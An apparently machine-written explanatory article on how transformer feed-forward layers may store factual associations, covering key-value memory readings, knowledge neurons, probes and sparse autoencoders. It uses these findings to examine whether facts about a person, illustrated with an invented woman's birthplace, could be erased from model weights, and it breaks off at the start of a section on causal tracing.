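# Feed-forward layers as key-value memories: where language models store facts, and what this means for personal data

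## What does it mean for a language model to store a fact?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers start with a network of arbitrary numbers, called weights, and adjust them on an enormous body of text until the predictions improve. After training, the weights stay fixed. Nobody enters a list of facts, but the finished model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without using a search engine or database. The link between the country and the city must therefore come from the weights. Researchers disagree about whether a given fact has its own location in the weights or emerges only from many weights acting together. This disagreement matters in practice for facts about living people, because European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of data about themselves.

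### One prompt, step by step

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how transformers complete short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next word is "Apple". The models studied include a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1.5 billion weights.

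The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common word is usually one token, but names are often split into several. The sprinter Pietro Mennea's name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The vocabulary has no entry for Mennea, or for nearly anyone else, so the model has to link whatever it stores about a person to a combination of tokens.

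Each token then gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from a table that the model learned in training. This vector is the first hidden state at that token's position. It passes through a stack of identical-looking blocks, one per layer, and each block adds two things to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings in a weighted mix of what those positions contain. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "by", so information about Beats Music can reach that token only through attention.

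The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a first matrix, applies a non-linearity (such as setting negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original hidden state. In one influential interpretation, the first matrix holds the keys of a memory and the second holds the values.

After the last block, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole process again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language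 Models* that every component writes to the hidden state by addition. The final scores are therefore a sum of contributions, one from each component, so it makes sense to ask which part of the network raised the score for "Apple".

Most of a language model's weights are in its feed-forward layers. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), in a standard design with a hidden state of length d, the attention part of each block has 4d² weights and the feed-forward layer has 8d², or two-thirds of the total. In the model the paper examines, d is 1,024, so each block has about 4.2 million attention weights and 8.4 million feed-forward weights. The feed-forward share is much higher in some newer designs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion weights under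 the feed-forward layers, about 98%. That model is a "mixture of experts", in which each block contains 128 alternative feed-forward networks and a small router picks four of them for each token. The size of the feed-forward layers makes them an obvious place to look for stored facts, but it does not show that the facts are there.

### Fact triples, and an invented person

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beats Music, owned by, Apple) or (France, capital, Paris). A triple separates the fact from any particular wording. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is governed from its capital, Paris" express the same triple, and a model that has learned the fact in any useful sense should handle both. But triples involve some simplification. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which takes its test facts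 from Wikipedia articles, treats facts as whole propositions instead, because the relation between two things in ordinary prose is often too complicated for a short label.

The running example for personal data is Teodora Vinkelaar, an invented private person who was born in Delft. Her only traces online are a local newsletter and an old school page, which both mention her birthplace and both ended up in a model's training data. The fact triple is (Teodora Vinkelaar, born in, Delft).

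### Three senses of "the model stores this"

Someone who claims that a model stores Vinkelaar's birthplace could mean any of the following.

- The model can produce the fact. Given the question where she was born, it outputs "Delft".
- An observer can read the fact from the hidden states. While the model processes her name, a simple tool applied to the vectors inside it recovers "Delft".
- Identifiable weights hold the fact. There is a small set of weights whose change would alter her birthplace and little else. Such a fact is localised.

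People slide easily from one of these claims to another, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

If the model produces the answer "Delft", it may have learned something about Vinkelaar, or it may have picked a well-known Dutch town to match her Dutch-looking surname. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of guessing with email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, using models whose training text is public. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an address in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed about 1% of the email addresses correctly. In those cases, an average of 90% of the address overlapped with text already in the prompt, compared with 50% in the failures. When they kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell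 to nearly zero. Their overlap measure uses the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, so it would miss a cue like Vinkelaar's Dutch-looking surname. A fair test for birthplaces, nationalities or religions has to compare her with other people who have similar names.

A model may also fail to produce a fact that its weights carry. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing answer, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The gap was widest for obscure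 subjects. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those; for the most-visited pages the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. A wrong answer about a little-known person is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored nothing about them.

This evidence still concerns outputs, since "encoded" here means that a sufficiently helpful prompt brings the fact out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states. They asked three open models of seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions on relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For each question they sampled a thousand answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then compared how well the model's own probabilities and a linear classifier trained on its hidden states ranked right answers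 above wrong ones. The classifier did better by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated that answer once in a thousand attempts.

That result is striking, but the method limits what it shows, because the researchers supplied the right answer and the classifier only had to recognise it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes a more general weakness of such tools, which are known as probes. A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but the rest of the network may never use it.

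Hidden states also differ from weights in that they exist only while the model is processing a particular text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes a stored fact as a standing disposition. The association between Michael Jordan and basketball is in the weights whether or not anyone is asking about Jordan, and it becomes active in the hidden states when his name comes up. Beckmann notes that in the simplest case a single weight could carry the association. In real networks, all the blocks below it jointly produce the hidden state at the end of a name, so finding "Delft" in that vector doesn't show which of several billion weights put it there.

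*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether a fact's position in the hidden states helps identify which layers to edit to change that fact. The study used causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores single hidden states to see which ones bring the right answer back. The layers that tracing picked out were mostly not the layers where changing the weights best changed the fact. Tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well an edit worked, beyond what the choice of layer alone predicted.

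### Reciting a sentence and answering a question about a person

"Memorisation" can refer to two different things. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a string from the training data word for word. A personal association is a fact triple about an identifiable person that the model can complete, in any wording. A model might have either one without the other, for example by reciting the newsletter's sentence about Vinkelaar when given its opening but being unable to say where she was born, or by answering that question correctly but being unable to recite anything.

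Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created the first of these situations on purpose in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Because the people were invented, the training data could not contain stray question-and-answer pages about them, as web text might for real people.

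When each person had just one biography, the models recited it with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute. They averaged 9.7% on questions about the people in the test half, and much of that came from birth dates, which always appeared directly after the name. Giving each person five biographies that stated the same facts in different wording raised the average to 41%. Shuffling the sentences as well raised it to 96.6%.

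A probe on the hidden states suggests why. A model trained on one biography per person had tied the employer to the preceding text, so the probe could identify the employer with only 2% accuracy until the token right before the employer's name. After training on varied biographies, the weights linked the attributes to the person, so the probe could identify all six with nearly 100% accuracy just after the person's name, before the text had mentioned any of them.

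With only two brief mentions, Vinkelaar looks more like the people with one biography. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, considerably improved answers about others who had only one. How a model handles an obscure person therefore depends partly on how much text about other people it was trained on. Their models were tiny by present standards and were trained on the same biographies hundreds of times, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial systems, but the separation between reciting and answering probably does. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial to acquiring knowledge rather than just memorising text.

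In models trained on real text, the two abilities are harder to separate. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) drew the distinction for personal data in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, using 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from a public archive of company emails. Given the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, their largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses. Given a plain prompt with the owner's name, it got one right. With a prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, it completed 1.24%, which Huang and colleagues attributed to the longer stretch of familiar text. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) instead credits association, because most of the correct answers to such prompts did not match anything the model could recite. The guessing that Luo and colleagues describe would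 also explain many of these answers, since people often build their address from their name. Email addresses are therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned something about a particular person, although they are easy to score.

### Why the form of storage matters for deletion

Suppose Vinkelaar wants her birthplace removed. In a customer database, her details form a record that stays intact and attached to her (Yeong, *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*), so the operator can find the row and delete it. A search engine can drop the index entries that lead from her name to the newsletter. A language model holds such information implicitly across its weights, with no link back to the documents it came from (Staufer 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*), so it has no row or entry to delete. Lawyers disagree about whether those weights count as personal data at all. The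 developer could block the answer with a filter, which would leave the weights unchanged. To change the weights instead, the developer would need to know which ones to change and what else they do, because the model still has to place Vermeer in Delft.

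## In what sense is a feed-forward layer a key-value memory?

A key-value memory stores pairs of keys and values. It compares a query with every key and returns the values whose keys match. In a neural network, unlike in a typical database, a key can match partially, so the memory returns a weighted sum of the values, in which the best matches have the most weight. A feed-forward layer does this kind of arithmetic. It is much less clear what the keys and values of a trained model represent, and whether any of them represent facts.

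### The layer as a sum of values

Let x be the hidden state that enters the layer, a row of d numbers. Leaving out some constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, each with n rows of d numbers, and f is the non-linearity. Row i of K is the key kᵢ and row i of V is the value vᵢ. Multiplying x by Kᵀ takes the dot product of x with every key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when x points in the same direction as the key. The non-linearity turns it into the memory coefficient mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ), and the multiplication by V adds up the values in those proportions:

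FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

One key together with its value is a neuron. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) credits the inventors of the transformer with first pointing out this reading. Geva and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on key-value memories, compared the layer's formula with that of a neural memory proposed by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2015, softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V. The two formulas differ only in the function f. Softmax coefficients add up to one, so a strong match with one key takes weight away from the others. The coefficients in the usual feed-forward layer have no fixed sum. With the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, every neuron may be inactive or a thousand may be active at once.

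Most recent models use a gated layer, which gives each neuron a second set of input weights and multiplies the two results to get the neuron's coefficient. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that the layer's output is still a weighted sum of values. But a gated coefficient can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value.

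### A worked example

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of three numbers reads the prompt "Vermeer was born in". The first number measures how much the text concerns Vermeer, the second measures how strongly the text suggests that a place name comes next, and the third is positive for Delft and negative for Paris. At the last token, the hidden state is x = (2, 1, 0). The feed-forward layer has three neurons and uses ReLU.

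| Neuron responds to | Key | x·k | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer and a place | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| A place | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Vermeer, but no place | (1, −3, 0) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

The output is 3·(0, 0, 0.5) + 1·(−1, 1, 0) + 0·(1, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 1.5). The model adds this to x and gets (1, 2, 1.5). If this is the last layer, each token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix.

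| Token | Unembedding vector | Score before → after | Probability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | (0, 1, 1) | 1 → 3.5 | 21% → 88% |
| Paris | (0, 1, −1) | 1 → 0.5 | 21% → 4% |
| paint | (1, 0, 0) | 2 → 1 | 58% → 7% |

In this toy model the birthplace is localised in the first neuron, since Delft and Paris would tie without it. But the neuron also responds to texts that call for a place and have nothing to do with Vermeer. For such a text, x = (0, 1, 0), its coefficient is still 1, which nudges the prediction towards Delft. A partial match can produce a positive dot product, so a neuron that serves one fact tends to affect others unless something cancels the effect.

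A person can design a feed-forward layer that works as a literal lookup table. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) design one with a neuron for each token in the vocabulary. Each neuron's key is its token's vector, and its value encodes how likely every other token is to come next. Trained layers are not organized this neatly, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each key responds to.

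### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues ran that experiment on a 16-layer transformer with 247 million weights, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, 65,536 in all. The researchers took the keys of ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they calculated the memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

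Annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, typically a shared last word. One key in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. From layer 10 upwards, more of the patterns were based on meaning. A key in layer 13 responded to time ranges such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. In a second test, deleting the last word of a triggering text changed the coefficient less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with the annotators' findings.

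This is good evidence that keys respond to recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence about what a neuron does most of the time. The 25 texts are the ones that activate a key most strongly out of millions, one annotator judged each key, and a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 to count. Keys are also awkward as memory addresses because they average 3.6 patterns each, so anyone who changes a neuron to affect one pattern risks disturbing the others.

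The patterns are mostly not facts. Although the model learned from an encyclopaedia, none of the examples Geva and colleagues print links a named subject to an object, as (France, capital, Paris) does. The closest is a key in layer 10 that responds to texts describing something as part of a group. The values in their examples supply the next word of a phrase, such as "each" after "bees and wasps resemble", "part" after "in large", and "line" after "one ship of the".

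Newer work on a larger model gives a similar picture. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together across many prompts, using ten million prompts for the search and another ten million for testing. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction a lot, but removing all the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are almost always active, changed it little. On 10.3% of the test prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups.

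Common phrases made up 42.3% of the classified groups, and suppression of particular tokens another 19.5%. One group of six neurons promotes "each" only where "each other" comes next. Retrieval and computation, a category that includes arithmetic, accounted for 3.7%. These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels. The search also covered only the last token of each prompt, so it could miss neurons that act earlier, for example at a person's name. The results show that small groups of neurons handle a good deal of routine language, but not how much factual recall they handle.

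### How well do values match their keys?

If a neuron is a memory in a strong sense, its value should predict the token that usually follows the pattern its key detects. Geva and colleagues tested this by multiplying each value by the unembedding matrix and comparing the top-scoring token with the one that followed the text that activated the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and from layer 11 the match rate rose to only about 3.5% of neurons.

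That is far above chance, which is about 0.0004% for a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens. The test is also strict, since it compares a single token with a single text. The researchers tried a looser test on the 100 values with the most confident top token, nearly all of them in the upper layers. For 46 of these, at least one of the key's 50 strongest triggers continued with that token, while the other 54 had no match.

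Single neurons also rarely determine a layer's output on their own. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In every layer the researchers examined, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in at least about 68% of cases. The exceptions were often easy predictions: 60% involved a common word such as "the" or "of", and 43% came after fewer than five tokens of text. The researchers suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns, while other predictions need a combination of neurons. If so, recalling a rarely mentioned personal fact, such as a birthplace that appears on only two obscure web pages, would probably need a combination.

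The layers then add their outputs to a hidden state that already encodes a tentative prediction. For roughly a third of the texts, the top token in the bottom few layers was already the model's final answer. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one was seldom the top token of the layer's own output. It was usually a third token, which ranked first only after the layer's output was added to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might work by ruling out the current top token.

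### Values as concepts

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found mostly the opposite in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They started from a consequence of the softmax formula. If e is the unembedding vector of a token, adding mᵢvᵢ to the hidden state multiplies the token's probability by exp(mᵢ · (e·vᵢ)), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The dot product e·vᵢ is fixed in the weights and ranks the whole vocabulary for that value. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the text and scales the neuron's effect. In the worked example, e·v₁ is 0.5 for Delft and −0.5 for Paris, and the coefficient is 3, so the first neuron multiplies Delft's probability by exp(1.5), about 4.5, and Paris's by exp(−1.5), about 0.22.

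The researchers sampled ten values per layer from the 16-layer Wikipedia model and a 12-layer GPT-2, and asked annotators to find a common theme among each value's top 30 tokens. Themes covered 55.1% of the tokens in the first model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes units and quantities, such as "kg" and "percent". The weak agreement in the earlier test fits values that promote themes better than it fits a table of next words, because a value that raises a family of tokens can help produce the right word without ranking it first.

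To test the veto idea, they looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. In GPT-2, these neurons gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that rose to the top and stayed there, and 0.1 to tokens that lost the top place. On average, the neurons displaced a token by raising others above it rather than by pushing it down. The last few layers were an exception, with some strongly negative scores. The token-suppressing groups that Shilov and colleagues found are also concentrated in the last layers.

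An intervention on GPT-2 supports this reading more directly. Geva and colleagues picked ten values whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 whatever the text. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. So a value's top tokens indicate its effect on the output, at least for a broad tendency like politeness. Geva and colleagues point out that the method leaves the information in the model unchanged and changes only how strongly it is expressed. Someone who wanted a fact about themselves erased could object that a method like this leaves the fact in the model.

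### The output matrix as a memory of its own

A second interpretation treats only the output matrix V as the memory. This is a linear associative memory, an idea that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traces to work by Anderson in 1972 and by Kohonen. The query is the full list of memory coefficients, and the answer is the layer's whole output. The list records how strongly each neuron responds, for example at the last token of a name. The literature also calls this list a key, but "coefficient vector" is clearer because the list is not the key of any one neuron.

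To store the output o for a coefficient vector c, one adds their outer product ocᵀ to the matrix, a grid that contains every entry of o multiplied by every entry of c. After several pairs the matrix is

W = o₁c₁ᵀ + o₂c₂ᵀ + o₃c₃ᵀ + …

(W is V with its rows and columns swapped.) Multiplying W by the first coefficient vector gives

Wc₁ = o₁(c₁·c₁) + o₂(c₂·c₁) + o₃(c₃·c₁) + …

If the coefficient vectors all have length one and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, every term but the first vanishes and the memory returns exactly o₁. If c₁·c₂ is instead 0.5, the memory returns o₁ plus half of o₂. A query about Vermeer would then return the vector for Delft plus half the vector for the birthplace of the person c₂ represents.

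Two vectors of 4,096 numbers that point in random directions are usually almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical in direction. Theoretical work, including Wang and Sato's, often assumes near-orthogonality, but a trained model's coefficient vectors are not random. With ReLU they contain no negative numbers, so two of them are exactly orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both, which is unlikely when hundreds are active at a time. Small overlaps also add up as the number of stored pairs grows, which limits how many facts the layer can hold.

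A matrix can return the right outputs for overlapping vectors if its entries compensate for the overlap, and training may well find such entries. The overlap still causes problems when someone later changes the matrix. Adding a correction r for the first vector, in the form rc₁ᵀ, also changes the output for the second by r multiplied by c₁·c₂. The rank-one edit in Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, which rewrites a single fact, uses a correction of this kind.

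Training adds outer products to a layer's weights. Irie and colleagues show that when plain gradient descent trains a linear layer, the final matrix equals the starting matrix plus one outer product for every training input. Each outer product pairs an input with the error signal it produced. In this sense the layer has stored its entire training history. The newsletter's sentence about Teodora Vinkelaar would have added an outer product for each of its tokens, in every layer it passed through. But the finished matrix contains only the total, and many different sets of pairs add up to the same total, so nobody can recover her contribution from the weights. The stored values are also error signals rather than facts. Most large models are trained with methods that rescale the update to each weight separately, so for them the equation is only an approximation.

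The same result holds for any linear layer, inside or outside a feed-forward block. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) uses one memory formula for linear layers, feed-forward layers and attention, changing only the function f. The formula alone is therefore no reason to look for facts in feed-forward layers rather than elsewhere. The paper also describes a model, designed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in which each memory is one written fact. Its keys have about seven non-zero entries out of 3,368, so they rarely overlap. In trained transformers, the keys are dense, and recalling one memory mixes in others.

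### How much do the coefficient vectors overlap?

Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025), in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, measured the angles between coefficient vectors in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The vectors were fairly close to orthogonal for randomly chosen tokens, as the theory requires, but significantly less so for the subjects of facts. The memory model is therefore least accurate for the tokens that matter most for editing, and Gupta and colleagues warn that changing one fact may have side effects on related ones.

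Other measurements suggest that similarity depends heavily on which subjects are compared. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) compared 200 pairs of subjects in two early-to-middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and found an average similarity close to zero. But for closely related subjects with similar names, it was about 0.5. When the researchers edited the model to say that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, its answer for the iPhone 11 changed too.

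*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found some overlap between subjects in every layer of every model it examined. Its most extreme example is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, their overlap was above 0.95, where 1 means that the layer processes the two names identically. This is probably because the surnames end in the same letters and the first layer has little information about the rest of the name. A later layer separates these two men better, but other subjects overlap there.

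A low average therefore gives little reassurance about personal data. An edit to Vinkelaar's birthplace most endangers the data of people with similar names, such as her relatives, and we can learn little about the risk to them from an average over unrelated subjects.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, many researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis and trained a second network to find better ones. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, it learns to reconstruct a vector from inside the model out of a large set of learned components, usually called features, while keeping only a few of them active at a time. For a vector x it computes

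x ≈ ReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)·W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices and b_enc and b_dec are constants. A penalty during training keeps most of the ReLU outputs at zero. The formula has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with the columns of W_enc as keys and the rows of W_dec as values. But the autoencoder is trained to be sparse and to copy its input, while the layer is trained to help predict text.

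Ye and colleagues therefore asked whether the additional network is worth training. They tested the original neurons of five models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. In one test, a language model describes what activates a feature and then uses the description to predict when the feature will be active on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78 and the original neurons 0.71. When the researchers kept only the ten most strongly active neurons at each token, the neurons' score rose to 0.77. A network with random weights scored 0.68, only 0.10 below the autoencoder features.

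Neither method was better on every measure. The autoencoder was better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable. The neurons were better at not splitting one simple concept across many features. Together, the neurons also describe the layer exactly, because they make up the layer, whereas the autoencoder's reconstruction captured about 70% of the variation in the layer's output. The most active neurons are easy to read, but the ten strongest captured only 16% of that variation, so most of what the layer does is in the rest.

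One of the tests, on facts, measures whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing another, such as its continent. In the middle layers of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the intended change succeeded in about 1% of cases or fewer, whether the edit was to neurons or to autoencoder features. The other attributes stayed the same more than 90% of the time, but this is only weak evidence that the edits are selective, because they rarely changed anything.

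One of the researchers inspected 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, reading ten texts that triggered each one without knowing which kind it was. Of the neurons, 8 responded to a concept, 6 to something superficial such as punctuation, and 36 to nothing recognisable. For the autoencoder features, the counts were 9, 6 and 35. Geva and colleagues had found patterns for all 160 keys they examined, but they used a different model and counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of a key's 25 texts.

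Ye and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the feed-forward layer's output from its input. By their measure, 66% of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron in the layer. The transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler parts, or it may have created features that the layer does not use. The comparison does not show which, and other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features even from transformers with random weights.

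Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable view of neurons by measuring their effect on the model's answers. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output, after multiplication by V has mixed all the neurons together. Using the memory coefficients instead cut the number of units needed to explain a behaviour by a factor of about 100. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

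They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into groups. Damping the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. A different neuron, in a group that promotes capitals in general, mattered across a set of 50 such questions. Rescaling its coefficient switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The model uses that neuron for the relation "capital of" across many states, so removing it to erase one capital would damage the others.

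## Which parts of a model does it need to recall a fact?

We can know what activates a neuron without knowing whether the model needs that neuron to answer a question. To find out, researchers switch off a component or replace its output while the model processes a prompt, then measure how the probability of the right answer changes. Some experiments change a few neurons, while others change ten layers at a time. They also look at different positions in the prompt, which explains some of the disagreement about where recall happens.

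### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few neurons express each fact. They studied the base version of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Its 12 feed-forward layers have 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They tested 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with almost nine wordings per relation on average.

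The researchers first scored how much each neuron contributed to an answer. Let m be the neuron's memory coefficient at the blank, and let P be the probability of the right answer. They raised the coefficient from 0 to m in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability responded along the way:

score = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the coefficient. This technique is called integrated gradients. If all the other neurons stay as they are, the score equals P(m) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when this neuron is turned off. In the worked example about Vermeer, turning off the first neuron lowers the probability of "Delft" from 88% to 42%, so that neuron's score is 0.46.

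A neuron might score well on one prompt only because of the wording, so Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored well on most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

Two facts with the same relation, such as two people's birthplaces, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to the relation rather than to any one subject.

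The researchers then set the coefficients of a fact's neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Doubling the coefficients raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high coefficients had hardly any effect in either direction. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 60% to about 43%, which may well leave the right answer the most probable. Some fall is also unsurprising, because the scoring method is designed to find neurons whose removal lowers the probability.

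A test on text from the web is more independent. Dai and colleagues collected passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average coefficient of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject. For the fact that the footballer Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai, the three neurons were most active on sentences that give his birthplace, and least active on sentences about him and the club Shanghai Shenhua. The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names appearing together. But a neuron that responds to any statement of a birthplace would produce the same result.

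Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations that often involve sensitive personal information. For place of birth, they took the 20 neurons that turned up most often and set their values to zero. BERT's perplexity on birthplaces roughly doubled, meaning it gave the right answers a lower probability, while its perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. This method is imprecise for someone like Teodora Vinkelaar, because it makes the model worse at recalling everyone's birthplace.

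### The same method finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which only the first is grammatical. The search found one neuron near the top of BERT for "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". It picked out the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those".

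Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use other plural words, such as "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It had the same effect on "scattered", even though that word can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. In their view, feed-forward layers store such "token expression patterns", which do not count as knowledge.

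By Niu and colleagues' measures, the neurons for grammar were about as concentrated as those for facts, and both kinds were in the topmost layers. Neither kind had much control over the final answer. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, the researchers cite an earlier evaluation on two other models, in which changing the knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

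The grammar result shows that the search will find a few influential neurons for many kinds of regularity, so finding them for a fact is not evidence of a special store for facts. It does not show that facts are stored elsewhere, since a feed-forward layer could easily hold both grammar and facts. The suppression results still show that these neurons contribute to the answer. But the answer usually keeps most of its probability without them, so they are a poor candidate for the place where the fact is held.

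Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where the model outputs the answer, so neurons in the top layers there may be helping to produce a word that the model has already retrieved from somewhere else.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used it to examine every position in the prompt for 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The method runs the model on each prompt three times.

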